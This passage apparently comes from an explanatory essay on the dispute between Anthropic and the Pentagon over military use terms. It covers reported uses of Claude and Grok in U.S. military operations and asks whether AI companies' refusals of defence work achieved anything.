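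Elon Musk's company xAI had also accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work, according to Axios. Some employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case. Google's staff had tried to change their own employer's policy in 2018, whereas those who joined the brief were defending a competitor.

### Language models in military operations

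Court papers provide the firmest evidence that armed forces use language models in operations. In April 2026 the appeals judges wrote that the department had begun using Claude in 2024 "in connection with various military operations" (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). In June the government disclosed in filings that, during that year's war with Iran, a version of xAI's Grok had run inside the Maven Smart System, the successor to the software Google had worked on. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and artificial intelligence officer, said the system had supported attacks on 2,000 targets in 96 hours.

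That is 500 targets a day, somewhat more than Israel's average in the first five weeks of its war in Gaza. The figure covers the whole Maven system, so it does not show how much Grok contributed.

Most evidence about particular uses of Claude comes from press reports. Newspapers reported in February 2026 that the U.S. military had used it in the raid that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. In March, The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* relayed a Washington Post report that the Pentagon was still using Claude to support its bombing of Iran, although the U.S. president had ordered agencies to stop using it. He had given them six months to stop, and the model was too deeply embedded in military systems to remove quickly.

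"Support" could mean summarising intelligence reports, proposing targets or drafting paperwork. None of these accounts shows that a language model controlled a weapon. Anthropic's limit on autonomous warfare would not have prevented Claude from recommending targets for officers to approve, even if those officers spent as little time on each target as the officers in Gaza said they had.

### What refusal achieved

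Companies' refusals have not stopped the work. Palantir took over from Google, and the Pentagon could turn to OpenAI and xAI when it broke with Anthropic. This is partly because one willing supplier is enough, unless a company that refuses has a much better model than the rest. If five laboratories can supply a model and each has a 50 per cent chance of refusing, independently of the others, the chance that all five refuse is about 3 per cent.

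Google's promise on weapons lasted almost seven years, and Anthropic's terms lasted about two. There is no public evidence that the military broke Anthropic's terms, but the company could not see what its users were doing, so it might not have known if they had.

Anthropic suffered much more for its refusal than Google had. It warned the court that the full ban could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. Government lawyers replied that the company's valuation had risen since the dispute began, but Lin attributed the rise to her March 2026 injunction, which had suspended the ban. The government also kept working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity skills, and news reports said that the National Security Agency had started using it. A company whose product was in less demand might have had to give in.

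The publicity may have mattered more than the refusal, as Wiener had hoped in 1947. Before February 2026, few people outside the department knew that it wanted suppliers to accept any lawful use or that it objected to a written limit on autonomous weapons. The dispute made both positions public. But Anthropic argued in its request for a rehearing that the September ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). If the ruling stands, a company that trains its model to refuse certain military tasks risks losing its defence business even if a court accepts that it meant no harm.
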